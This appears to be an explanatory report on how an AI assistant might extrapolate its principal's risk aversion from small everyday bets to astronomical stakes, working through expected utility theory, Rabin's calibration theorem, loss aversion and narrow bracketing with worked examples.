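# Extrapolating a person's risk aversion from everyday stakes to astronomical stakes

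## The assistant's task and the terms it needs

Risk aversion is the tendency to prefer a sure amount to a gamble whose average payoff is as large or larger. Economists estimate it from ordinary choices, such as the bets people turn down and the insurance they buy. Most of these choices involve everyday stakes, meaning gains and losses from a few dollars to a few months' income. Extrapolating a person's risk aversion to astronomical stakes means using her choices at everyday stakes to settle a choice over resources many orders of magnitude beyond anyone's present wealth, such as the output of stars. Nobody faces such a choice today, but an AI assistant acting for a person might one day, and it would need some basis for deciding which gambles to take.

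### Mara and the test gamble

Mara has lifetime wealth of $300,000. She turns down a coin flip that would either lose her $100 or gain her $110, although she would gain $5 on average. She is the principal of an AI assistant, meaning the person it chooses for. The assistant must choose between giving her 10^20 times her present resources for sure and giving her a coin flip between 10^40 times her present resources and no change. This report calls this choice the test gamble.

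The risky option yields 5 × 10^39 times Mara's present resources on average, which is 5 × 10^19 times as much as the sure option. An assistant that compared only averages would choose the risky option. It would also have accepted the coin flip that she refused.

Dollars are a poor guide to multiples this large because no economy exists in which to spend them, but energy gives a physical sense of the scale. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* puts the energy supply of the United States in 2025 at about 270 gigajoules per person, a steady flow of 8.6 kilowatts. If that is Mara's share, 10^20 times as much is 8.6 × 10^23 watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, so the sure option is roughly 1/470 of the Sun's output, or more than four million times all the sunlight that Earth intercepts. The large prize, 10^40 times her share, equals the light of about two million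 galaxies as bright as the Milky Way.

That prize is close to a physical ceiling. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe anything leaving Earth now could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light can only reach galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. Ord estimates that this region holds some 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, with a combined output of about 4 × 10^46 watts. *A Map of the Universe* gives an older estimate of 2 × 10^21 stars. The large prize is therefore about 1/470 of all the starlight within reach. Using the world average of 73 gigajoules per person instead of the American figure lowers both fractions to about 1/1,700. If spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach about a thousandth as much matter, and Mara's prize would be twice the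 available starlight. Starlight is a conservative measure, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass, and Ord notes that dropping matter into black holes could release far more energy.

### Utility curves and certainty equivalents

The standard tool for such choices is expected utility theory. It starts from a utility curve, a function u that assigns a number to each level of wealth. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a gamble that leaves a person with wealth x with probability p and with wealth y otherwise, it is

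p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y).

If the person follows the theory, she picks the option with the highest expected utility. Utilities have no natural unit or zero, so adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, changes none of her choices.

Schilbach's MIT lecture course *Psychology and Economics* (2020) uses the example of a person whose wealth is equally likely to be $50,000 or $100,000. If her utility is the natural logarithm of her wealth, the two outcomes have utilities of 10.82 and 11.51, and the gamble has an expected utility of 11.17.

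The logarithm is a concave curve, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Going from $50,000 to $75,000 adds 0.41, while going from $75,000 to $100,000 adds only 0.29. A person with a concave curve would rather have the average of a gamble for certain than take the gamble, because falling below the average loses more utility than rising the same amount above it gains.

Her certainty equivalent is the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble. Here it is $70,711, the wealth whose logarithm is 11.17. The average payoff is $75,000, so she would give up to $4,289 on average to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call this difference the risk premium.

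Two families of curves do most of the work in applied economics. Under constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, utility is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where α is a positive number that measures how averse to risk the person is. Her attitude to a fixed dollar bet stays the same however rich she becomes. With α = 0.0001 per dollar, an even chance of winning or losing $1,000 carries a risk premium of about $50, whether she owns ten thousand dollars or ten million.

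Under constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, utility is

u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w when γ = 1,

and her attitude to a fixed percentage bet stays the same. With γ = 2, an even chance of gaining or losing a tenth of her wealth carries a premium of 1% of that wealth, so $3,000 for Mara today and $30,000 if she were ten times richer.

CRRA curves handle large multiples of wealth easily, so they are a natural first choice for the test gamble. Here w is wealth as a multiple of Mara's present resources. With γ = 1, utility is log w, so the status quo has utility 0, the sure option 46.05 and the large prize 92.10. The risky option, an even chance of the status quo or the large prize, averages 46.05, so a person with this curve would be indifferent between it and the sure option. With γ = 2, utility is −1/w. The status quo is then worth −1 and both prizes are worth almost exactly 0, so the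 risky option is worth −1/2, the same as a sure doubling of her present resources.

| γ | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 | Certainty equivalent of the risky option in the test gamble, as a multiple of present resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $72,855 | 2.5 × 10^39 |
| 1 | $70,711 | 10^20 |
| 2 | $66,667 | 2 |
| 5 | $58,566 | 1.19 |

Raising γ from 0.5 to 2 changes the everyday answer by about $6,200 and the astronomical answer by 39 orders of magnitude. In the test gamble, any γ below 1 favors the gamble and any γ above 1 favors the sure option. According to Schilbach, economists often assume a value between 0 and 2, based on people's larger financial choices. That range is narrow enough for much of household finance, but it doesn't determine which option to choose in the test gamble.

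No curve in the range explains Mara's refusal well. With a logarithmic curve and $300,000 in wealth, she would value the coin flip at $4.98, two cents less than its average payoff, and would accept it. She would refuse only if her curve bent far more sharply, and the economist Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem shows that such a curve implies absurd choices about larger bets.

### What a refusal can express

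In expected utility theory, the shape of Mara's utility curve accounts entirely for her refusal. Her actual reason could be one of several, and these do not all have the same implications for the test gamble.

Each extra dollar may matter less to her the more money she has. She would then want what she gives up by losing $100 more than what she could buy with an extra $110. If this fully explains her choice, her attitude to the test gamble should depend on what vast resources could do for her, and the coin flip gives no evidence about that. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that it is not obvious how good astronomical resources would be for people now alive. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. On the other hand, future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom sees no clear reason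 why the value of those must fall off sharply.

Or she may dislike risk as such. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree that dinner at a fashionable restaurant is worth more than twice dinner at a mediocre one. They also agree that they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of one at the other. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate chooses the mediocre one. If missing out counts as zero, the fashionable restaurant has the higher expected utility for both of them, so Kate's choice reflects something besides what she values and believes. One could reply that she values reliability and that this belongs in her utilities. Some theories instead represent the attitude to risk with a function separate from the utility curve. Stefánsson and Bradley,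 in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, report the complaint that the orthodox theory conflates two attitudes, but they also object that a separate function separates the attitude to risk from what the person wants. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that the ordinary utility curve can already reflect both the marginal utility of money and the attitude to "pure risk".

Schilbach treats expected utility as the standard model of risk aversion, while Clatterbuck and colleagues say that maximizing expected utility requires strict risk neutrality. These claims are compatible because Schilbach is talking about gambles over money and Clatterbuck and colleagues about gambles over utility. Neutrality about utility is still a demanding condition. A coin flip that wins 10 units of utility or loses 1 has the same expected utility as one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, and most people would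 feel very differently about the two. The everyday notion of risk aversion doesn't settle which usage to adopt because, as O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018) point out in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, it is not closely tied to expected utility. From here on, this report uses the term broadly, to mean a preference for the sure thing when the gamble is over money or resources, whatever the reason for that preference.

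Finally, Mara may have refused the bet by mistake, perhaps because she misjudged the odds or said no before working out what the bet was worth. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) treats people's actual choices as the result of both what they want and the errors they make. One of its examples is workers who put all their retirement savings into their employer's stock. Surveys find that workers on average think their employer's stock is less risky than a diversified fund, so this choice may owe more to confusion than to a taste for risk. If Mara's refusal was a similar mistake, it gives the assistant no risk preference to extrapolate to larger stakes.

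### Predicting Mara and choosing for her

Because Mara's choice could be mistaken, the assistant has two possible tasks. It could try to predict what she would choose if someone offered her the test gamble, or it could try to find out what should be chosen for her. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. Using the same theory for both tasks makes them easy to confuse.

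Beshears and colleagues call the preferences that fit a person's behavior her revealed preferences, and those that represent her actual interests her normative preferences. The assistant needs the normative ones but has mostly the revealed ones to work from. Retirement plans show how far the two can differ. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for new employees' savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Someone who knew the default could predict enrollment quite well and still have no idea whether joining was good for the employees.

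Whether an assistant should adopt its principal's attitude to risk is a separate question. Clatterbuck and colleagues take three positions from the philosopher Johanna Thoma: the assistant may use any reasonable attitude, it must use a particular attitude fixed on other grounds, or it must defer to the principal's own. Their choice among these depends partly on why the attitude matters to the principal. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet, and the bet pays off. The client has lost something she values if she cares about not having her savings put at risk, but not if caution was only her strategy for getting money. Deferring to the client can also be difficult, because she may be cautious both about each investment and about ending up poor in old age, and the safest investments can leave her poorer in the end. The adviser then has to decide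 which caution to follow.

Human advisers have always had this problem, but mostly with stakes their clients roughly understand. AI agents, as Clatterbuck and colleagues use the term, can carry out complex actions with little supervision, and a person may come to hand them decisions about which she has neither experience nor intuition. Beshears and colleagues list limited personal experience among the warning signs that choices do not reveal a person's interests. People learn to return a rented video on time by paying a late fee, whereas a middle-aged worker gets almost no feedback on whether she is saving enough until it is too late. The test gamble is an extreme case of limited experience, because nobody has ever had 10^20 times her present resources and learned how much she still wanted more. By comparison, the largest lotteries in a landmark field experiment with farmers in India were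 worth more than a month's income.

So the assistant has to begin with Mara's small refusals. It must work out what they imply under expected utility, and which of the reasons behind them bear on large stakes, before it asks her about bigger gambles and fits a curve to her answers. It must then separate what resources are worth to her from her attitude to risk, and work out what she would think on reflection. Much of this will stay uncertain, so the assistant also needs a way to act in the meantime, and the people relying on it need a way to test whether an AI model can do the job.

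## What Rabin's theorem says about small and large bets

Suppose Mara would turn down a coin flip that would lose her $100 or gain her $110, however rich or poor she was. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), Rabin proved that if she also follows expected utility theory, with a concave utility curve over her total wealth, she must turn down a coin flip that would lose her $1,000 or gain her any sum, even a billion dollars. Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second if the prize were large enough. At least one of Rabin's assumptions must therefore be false of most people who would refuse the first bet, and economists disagree about which.

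### Arrow and Hansson before Rabin

Kenneth Arrow had pointed out the source of the problem in *Essays in the Theory of Risk-Bearing* (1971). Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and a person with a straight utility curve cares only about a bet's average payoff. Someone who follows expected utility theory with a smooth utility curve should therefore be almost neutral about small risks.

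On the logarithmic curve, Mara's coin flip carries a risk premium of two cents. If both stakes were ten times larger, the average gain would be $50 and the premium $1.84. If they were a hundred times larger, the figures would be $500 and about $184. The average gain grows in proportion to the stakes and the premium roughly with their square, so risk matters little unless the stakes are a sizeable part of her wealth. She would refuse the original flip only if her curve bent sharply within a couple of hundred dollars. If it kept bending at that rate, further gains would be worth almost nothing to her once she was a few thousand dollars richer.

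The philosopher Bengt Hansson pointed out this consequence twelve years before Rabin, in *Risk aversion as a problem of conjoint measurement* (1988). The paper opens with a dialogue in which a decision analyst offers a gambler either one copy of a book for sure or an even chance of no copies or three. The gambler takes the one copy, and the analyst calls him risk averse. The gambler protests that he loves risk but has no use for a second or third copy. Hansson presents the choice as showing how useful the copies are to the gambler and nothing about his temperament.

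Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) work through Hansson's example with money in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*. In this example, however much money a person has, she is indifferent between gaining $1 for sure and an even chance of gaining $3 or nothing. One utility function that fits is u(x) = 1 − a^x, where x is her wealth in dollars and a is about 0.618. Utility never rises above 1, and each extra dollar closes 38% of the remaining gap. She would therefore rather gain $1 for sure than take a one-in-four chance of gaining $1 million.

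### The assumptions and the proof

Rabin showed that the problem does not depend on a particular formula for the curve. He assumed that a person judges a gamble by the expected utility of her total wealth afterward, that her utility curve rises with wealth and is concave, and that she refuses the small bet at every wealth level in some range.

Rabin's argument depends heavily on the last assumption, because a single refusal implies very little. Mara's curve could have a kink at exactly $300,000, with a slope of 1.2 below it and 1 above it. She would then refuse the coin flip today but accept it tomorrow if she found $100. Rabin's argument assumes that nobody's caution is tied to one exact level of wealth like this.

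The proof also assumes that Mara believes the stated odds. If she thinks her chance of winning is below 47.6%, she expects the bet to lose money on average and can refuse it even if her utility curve is straight. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) repeats Rabin's exercise with probabilities inferred from the person's own willingness to bet. Refusing a bet then implies only refusing more extreme and less desirable bets. This is a weak objection for an ordinary coin, since most people know the odds. It matters more when an assistant tries to infer risk aversion from investments or insurance, where it may not know what probabilities its principal had in mind.

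Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a short version of the proof for Mara's bet. Let u′(w) be her marginal utility at wealth w, meaning the utility of one more dollar there. If she refuses the coin flip at w, the $110 she might win adds no more utility than the $100 she might lose takes away:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Because the curve is concave, each of the 110 dollars on the left is worth at least u′(w + 110), and each of the 100 dollars on the right is worth at most u′(w − 100). Therefore

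110 · u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 · u′(w − 100).

A dollar at w + 110 is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at w − 100. If she still refuses the bet each time she becomes another $210 richer, her marginal utility falls by at least the same factor with each step, so after t steps it is at most (10/11)^t of its starting value. A rise of $10,000 contains 47 full steps, so an extra dollar is then worth at most about 1% of what it was worth at the start.

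Adding up the steps gives an upper limit on the utility of any gain. The first $210 adds at most 210 times her present marginal utility, the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … sums to 11, so no gain, however large, can add more than 2,310 times her present marginal utility. The first $210 she loses lowers her utility by at least 210 times her present marginal utility, the next $210 by at least 11/10 of that, and so on. Losing $1,680, which is eight steps, lowers it by at least 2,401 times her present marginal utility. That outweighs any possible gain, so she must refuse the bet.

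A tighter count brings the figure down to Rabin's $1,000. Let r be the utility of the last $100 Mara owns. Her refusal means that the next $110 adds less than r. If she would also refuse after gaining that $110, the following $110 adds less than the $100 just below it, which holds at most 10/11 of the utility of the previous step. All gains together therefore add at most 11r. On the way down, the first $200 costs at least 2r, and each further $200 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $200 before it. Losing $1,000 costs at least

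2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.21r,

which is more than 11r.

If a person refuses a slightly better bet, the same result holds at an even smaller loss. If she refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $125 at all wealth levels, no gain can raise her utility by more than 5r, while losing $600 lowers it by at least 7.6r. She must then refuse a coin flip between losing $600 and gaining any sum.

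These results don't help with the test gamble. If Mara refused the $100 flip at every level of wealth, the first eight $110 gains above her present wealth would provide more than half of all the utility she had left to gain. She would then prefer a sure $880 to a coin flip between nothing and any prize, however large. An assistant that accepted all the assumptions would choose the sure option, 10^20 times her present resources, but it would make the same choice if the sure option were only $880.

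### When the refusals stop at $300,000

Nobody can observe Mara's choices at every level of wealth, so Rabin also worked out what follows if she refuses the flip only when her wealth is below $300,000. The table gives results from both versions. In the right-hand column she starts with $290,000.

| Possible loss in an even-odds bet | Gain she refuses if she refuses lose $100/gain $110 at every wealth level | Gain she refuses from $290,000 if she refuses lose $100/gain $110 below $300,000 |
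|---|---|---|
| $400 | $550 | $550 |
| $600 | $990 | $990 |
| $800 | $2,090 | $2,090 |
| $1,000 | any sum | $718,190 |
| $2,000 | any sum | $12,210,880 |
| $20,000 | any sum | $160,000,000,000 |

The right-hand column is still absurd, since hardly anyone with $290,000 would turn down a bet with even chances of winning $12 million or losing $2,000. But every entry in it is finite, and the reason for this determines how far the theorem applies.

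The $1,000 loss lowers Mara's utility by at least 12.21r, and the first $10,000 of any gain, which takes her to $300,000, raises it by at most 11r. The remaining 1.21r has to come from wealth above $300,000. By then her marginal utility has fallen to less than a five-thousandth of its starting value, so the theorem implies that she needs at least roughly another $708,000 to accept the bet. Above $300,000, however, the assumptions require only that her utility curve keeps rising and does not bend upward, so it could be a straight line. In that case some gain is large enough to make her accept, because a rising straight line eventually reaches any height.

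Safra and Segal (2006), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, make this straight line explicit in a proof that also works with much shorter ranges. If a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every wealth level in a $20,000 range, then at the bottom of that range she also refuses to risk $3,450 for an even chance of $10 million. She would not pay even four cents for a 1-in-100,000 chance of the $10 million. If the range is $30,000, then at the top of it she turns down a nearly certain million dollars because of a 1-in-1,700 risk of losing $30,000. With the $20,000 range, each additional million dollars of possible gain raises the loss at which the proof guarantees a refusal by only about $114. Although this slope is tiny, that loss is still enormous when the possible gain is 10^40 times Mara's wealth.

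So the extrapolation fails first at medium stakes, such as a few thousand dollars against a few million. At astronomical stakes, the result depends on the shape of the utility curve beyond the range the refusals cover. Mara has $300,000, the top of the range in Rabin's second table. The assistant could fit every choice she makes below $300,000 with any of three curves that differ only above that point. If the curve runs straight from there, the assistant would choose the risky option. If it continues as a logarithm, the assistant would find her almost exactly indifferent. If it keeps bending as sharply as before, the assistant would choose the sure option.

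To settle the matter, though, the assistant only needs to assume that Mara would keep refusing the $100 flip at every level of wealth from $300,000 to $413,000. Each $110 step then adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the one before, so by the end the utility per step has shrunk by a factor of more than 10^42. Even if utility rose in a straight line from there on, all the wealth between $413,000 and the large prize would add less utility than the first $113,000 did. The sure option already includes that $113,000, so an even chance of the large prize can't match it. Each additional $2,700 of wealth over which she is assumed to refuse the flip extends the result to a prize ten times larger.

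An assumption about how Mara would treat a $100 bet if she were somewhat richer can therefore determine what the assistant does with galaxies. The assumption seems modest, since people don't usually gamble very differently when their wealth rises by a third. Disputes over Rabin's premises are largely about whether this assumption is true and whether utility should be a function of wealth at all.

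### Utility of wealth or utility of income

Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler concluded in 2001 that expected utility theory was an "ex-hypothesis". Cox and Sadiraj reply that the argument defeats only one version of the theory. The axioms behind expected utility specify how a person combines probabilities with utilities, but not what the utilities are about. Rabin defined utility over total wealth, but one could define it over income instead, meaning the amount that a gamble adds or takes away.

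On an income curve, the person's wealth doesn't enter the calculation, so a refusal at every level of wealth is only one fact about the curve near zero, and the chain from one step to the next can't start. Cox and Sadiraj illustrate this with a curve on which each dollar lost lowers utility by 0.9 units and a gain of y dollars raises it by about y^0.9. A person with this curve refuses to risk $100 for anything under about $149, so she turns down Mara's coin flip whether she is rich or poor. But she will risk $1,680 for $3,412, and $20,000 for $53,470. These choices are cautious but not ridiculous. She would choose the risky option in the test gamble by a huge margin, though the exponent 0.9 is only illustrative.

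Cox and Sadiraj defend the income version, but in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2001) they note that someone with a pure income curve would put the same number of dollars into a risky asset whatever her wealth, which they find implausible. They therefore propose a curve that takes initial wealth and income as separate inputs rather than simply adding them together. With this curve, a person can take more risk as she gets richer, and Rabin's argument still doesn't apply.

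Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, objects that this is no longer expected utility in the sense that made the theory attractive. Economists often write the utility curve in terms of gains and losses for convenience. This is harmless as long as the starting point stays fixed, because every gain then corresponds to one level of final wealth. But Cox and Sadiraj need a starting point that moves with the person, so her choices depend on what she counts as her starting point as well as on her final wealth. Wakker identifies this with the reference dependence of prospect theory, the main psychological rival to expected utility, and adds that Rabin himself proposed loss aversion as the most likely explanation of the refusals.

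A person with Cox and Sadiraj's curve prefers an even chance of receiving $900 or $1,110 to receiving $1,000 for sure. But if she receives the $1,000 first and comes to think of it as hers, she refuses a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $110, even though the possible final amounts are the same in both cases.

Both sides trace the refusals to gains and losses instead of total wealth, so their dispute about what people do is partly about terminology. The difference matters more for an assistant that has to choose on Mara's behalf. Wakker thinks expected utility over final wealth has a claim to be rational, unlike a curve with a shifting starting point. If he is right, an income curve may predict Mara's refusals well and still be a poor guide to what she should get. Cox and Sadiraj can answer that an income curve is consistent with the axioms, but an assistant that used one would need a reason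 to prefer one description of the test gamble to another.

Their paper also shows that a different pattern of refusals of small bets leads to similar absurdities under prospect theory and other rivals to expected utility. Wakker accepts the algebra but denies that people show that pattern.

### Whether anyone refuses at every level of wealth

Other defenders of expected utility still define utility over total wealth but reject the third assumption. Watt (2002), in *Defending Expected Utility Theory*, and Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, argue that the refusals Rabin assumes would require far more risk aversion than economists have measured. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano conclude that the paradox appears only when the risk aversion coefficient is outside the empirically relevant range.

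With a CRRA curve and γ = 1, a person refuses a bet to lose $100 or gain $110 only if her total wealth is at most $1,100. With γ = 2, the limit is $2,200. To refuse at $300,000, Mara would need a γ of about 270, far above the usual range of 0 to 2. On this view, a person with an ordinary curve might refuse the bet when nearly penniless but would accept it long before reaching a middle-class income, and the chain of refusals would end there.

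This defense protects the theory but contradicts Mara's case, since she has $300,000 and did refuse. Wakker makes a more general version of this objection. The critics assume expected utility when they use estimates from other data to infer how people would answer. That is a reasonable way to work out what an expected utility maximizer would do, but it can't show that real people are expected utility maximizers. Safra and Segal add that a range of less than $40,000 is enough for absurd results, and it is harder to believe that a person's attitude to a $100 bet would change completely over so short a range.

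Rabin and Thaler answered Watt by citing dozens of laboratory experiments in which people turn down far better bets for smaller stakes. Harrison and colleagues think Rabin and Thaler misunderstood what needs testing. The experiments show that people with different amounts of wealth refuse small bets. They don't show that the same person would refuse a small bet at many levels of wealth, as Rabin assumes, because different people may have different utility curves.

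To test it directly, Harrison and colleagues varied the sums offered to each participant, using a design from an earlier paper by Cox and Sadiraj. They gave 590 undergraduates at Georgia State University 28 choices between a safe amount and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. The safe amount, which they call lab wealth, ranged from $15 to $135. One choice was between $15 for sure and an even chance of $7 or $25, and another was between $135 for sure and an even chance of $127 or $145. In both, the gamble amounts to losing $8 or gaining $10 relative to the safe amount. Each student made 100 choices in all, including these 28, and the experimenters paid out one at random.

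The students' caution fell quickly as their lab wealth rose. In the statistical model that Harrison and colleagues prefer, the chance of a safe choice fell from 68% at $15 of lab wealth to 50% at around $60 and 33% at $135. The researchers conclude that the paradox has no factual basis for this population.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption, which Harrison and colleagues state explicitly, that students add the money in the laboratory to everything else they own. If they do, their utility curves bend noticeably at one level of lifetime wealth and have straightened out by $120 above it. That would be a strange coincidence among 590 people with different amounts of money. It seems more likely that they considered only the sums on the screen, where $8 is more than half of $15 but a small part of $135.

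Wakker had already separated two questions that the experiment treats as one. The first is whether people at many levels of wealth refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. The second is whether someone who can receive an amount x for sure prefers it to an even chance of x − 10 or x + 11, for many values of x. The two are equivalent under expected utility over final wealth, but not under a theory in which the reference point for gains and losses can move. Wakker finds the first pattern very plausible. For the second, he calculates that a person who values a gain of x dollars at x^0.88, a standard estimate from prospect theory, would refuse the gamble up to x = $14 and accept it from $15 on. The Georgia State students faced the second kind of question, and they became more willing to gamble as x rose, roughly as such a curve predicts, though at higher amounts. Their choices therefore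 don't contradict the first pattern, but they count against inferring from it that people would also refuse the second gamble at many values of x.

Rabin's proof is about a person who always refuses the small bet, but people asked similar questions repeatedly don't always choose the same way. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) studies choices that reflect a person's utilities with some noise, and finds that predictions from small stakes still go wrong at stakes outside the observed range. In such models, a more risk-averse person can choose the safer option less often than a less risk-averse one. Averaging over many small choices would give the assistant a better estimate of how often Mara refuses, but it would not by itself make the extrapolation safe.

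If Mara is like the students, she may refuse to risk $100 of her own money but accept nearly the same gamble when it is presented as a choice between two sums to receive. The assistant could not fit one curve over final wealth to both answers without adding a bend at her current wealth. It would do better to find out why she refused before assuming she would refuse again at $413,000.

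## Why people refuse small bets, and which reasons apply to large ones

A utility curve that bends enough to explain Mara's refusal also implies absurd choices over a few thousand dollars, so the diminishing value of money is probably not her reason. The main alternatives are loss aversion, narrow bracketing and an imprecise sense of amounts of money, and all three could affect her at once. The assistant has to tell them apart before it extends her caution to larger stakes, because a reason that explains her caution over $100 may not apply to the test gamble, or may be an error she would not want the assistant to repeat.

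### Loss aversion

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, with both measured from a reference point such as present wealth. In the simplest version, a dollar gained counts as 1 and a dollar lost counts as λ. Mara's coin flip is then worth

½ × 110 − ½ × 100λ,

which is negative whenever λ is above 1.1. Estimates of λ tend to be around 2. A person with λ = 2 won't risk $100 for less than $200, and by the same rule she won't risk $20,000 for less than $40,000. She is cautious at both scales but not absurd at either. Her curve has a single kink, which moves with her as she gets richer, so the bends don't accumulate as they do in Rabin's proof.

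An experiment with 77 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam distinguished loss aversion from some other explanations for refusing small bets. Of these students, 88% refused a coin flip to win €11 or lose €10. Giving too little weight to the chance of winning seems to explain little of this. The researchers estimated, for each student, the probability of winning at which the gain and the loss would get equal weight, which averaged 52%. When they offered each student the bet at that probability, 87% still refused. The students' other choices showed no sign of a curved utility function over such small sums.

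The researchers then described the same final amounts in two ways. In one version the students received some money and could risk €10 of it to win €11, and 78% declined. In the other they chose between €10 for sure and a gamble on €21 or nothing, and 62% took the sure amount. A theory in which only final wealth matters can't explain the difference. But the difference is about 12 students, and most of the group still chose the sure amount when the description didn't mention a loss. Either some of them thought of the €10 as already theirs, or something besides loss aversion made them cautious.

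The assistant could ask Mara the same pair of questions. It could give her $100 and ask whether she would risk it to win $110, and on another day ask her to choose between $100 for sure and an even chance of $210 or nothing. If she refuses the first gamble and accepts the second, loss aversion is the likely reason.

Loss aversion of this strength matters little in the test gamble unless the choice is already close. Neither option is a loss relative to Mara's present resources. If she regards the sure option as already hers, taking the gamble means risking 10^20 times her present resources for a chance of 10^40 times. Doubling the weight of that loss makes no difference to her choice when the gain is 10^20 times as large, provided the curve is straight apart from the kink.

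Loss aversion might also change with the stakes. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, proposes a model in which losses carry a penalty that shrinks as the outcomes of a gamble spread further apart. Under this model, strong caution about $100 does not imply absurd choices about large bets. The model also selects the reference point by maximizing a formula, so nobody has to supply one. Both features would suit an assistant that has to work at unfamiliar scales. However, the model assumes the shrinking penalty as an axiom, so it is not evidence that Mara's own loss aversion would fade. It also assumes that prizes have an upper limit, and the penalty vanishes as the gain approaches that limit. The assistant would have to choose the limit to apply the model to the test gamble.

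### Samuelson's colleague and narrow bracketing

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague declined because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept if he could make 100 such bets.

If the colleague wins W of the 100 tosses, his total gain in dollars is

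200W − 100(100 − W) = 300W − 10,000.

He loses money only if he wins 33 or fewer of the 100 tosses, which has a probability of about 0.00044 (the sum of C(100, k)/2^100 for k from 0 to 33). Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* gives the probability as 1 in 2,300 and the average gain as $5,000. The worst case, a loss of $10,000, has a probability of about 1 in 10^30.

Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximizer could not have both of his colleague's preferences, provided that he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the tosses. The first 99 tosses could leave him anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. If he would refuse one more toss at every point in that range, he must prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. More tosses make a loss less likely, but they also raise the amount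 he could lose. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked to divide the bet instead. With 100 tosses at $2 against $1, the chance of losing money is still 1 in 2,300, but the most he can lose is $100.

The proof requires that the person keep refusing single tosses across the whole range of incomes. Samuelson warned that a long sequence could be acceptable if single tosses became acceptable at higher incomes. In *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) notes that later economists gave examples of expected utility maximizers who accept many gambles together that they would refuse one at a time.

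A more natural explanation is that the colleague judged the single toss by itself and the 100 tosses as a whole. Psychologists call the first habit narrow bracketing. If he is also loss averse, and gives losses slightly more than twice the weight of gains, one toss looks bad but 100 tosses look good, because together they almost never end in a net loss. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had once told Samuelson that a coward is someone who refuses a bet at two-to-one odds even when he can choose his side. In a footnote, Samuelson considered that such a person's utility curve might have a corner at his present wealth, but dismissed this as a quibble because Ulam could give the man a dollar to move him off the corner. That reply works if the corner stays at a fixed level of wealth, but a loss-averse person may soon think of the extra dollar as his own, which moves the corner to his new wealth.

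Offering Mara 100 of her own flips would be a poor test because her bet is much less favorable. She would gain $500 on average but have a 31% chance of losing money, and she would need nearly 5,000 flips to reduce that chance to 1 in 2,300. The assistant could ask about 1,000 flips, on which she would gain $5,000 on average and have about a 7% chance of losing money. It should show her the spread of possible totals, since people often underestimate how much averaging reduces risk. If she accepts the 1,000 flips but still refuses a single one, she is probably bracketing narrowly.

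*A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) describes bracketing as a way to save effort. In Zhang's model, a person replaces each source of risk with its certainty equivalent before considering them together. Her investments therefore don't affect how she judges a coin flip, and she can be cautious about small bets without being absurdly cautious about large ones. Zhang cites an experiment by Ellis and Freeman in which most people bracketed either narrowly or broadly, and only about 5% were best described as doing something in between, so the assistant shouldn't assume that Mara brackets halfway.

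An assistant that can add up many risks at once doesn't need this shortcut, which is a reason not to copy it. Bracketing could still affect how it evaluates the test gamble. Suppose Mara's utility is the logarithm of her resources. What she already has is negligible beside either prize, but including it changes the result. If the assistant includes it, the two options are tied. If the assistant applies the logarithm to the prizes alone, winning nothing has a utility of minus infinity, so it would refuse any gamble that might leave her with no prize.

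### An imprecise sense of numbers

People who glance at a cloud of dots misjudge how many there are, and their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) proposes that people judge amounts of money with similar imprecision when they decide quickly, even though they can read the figures correctly.

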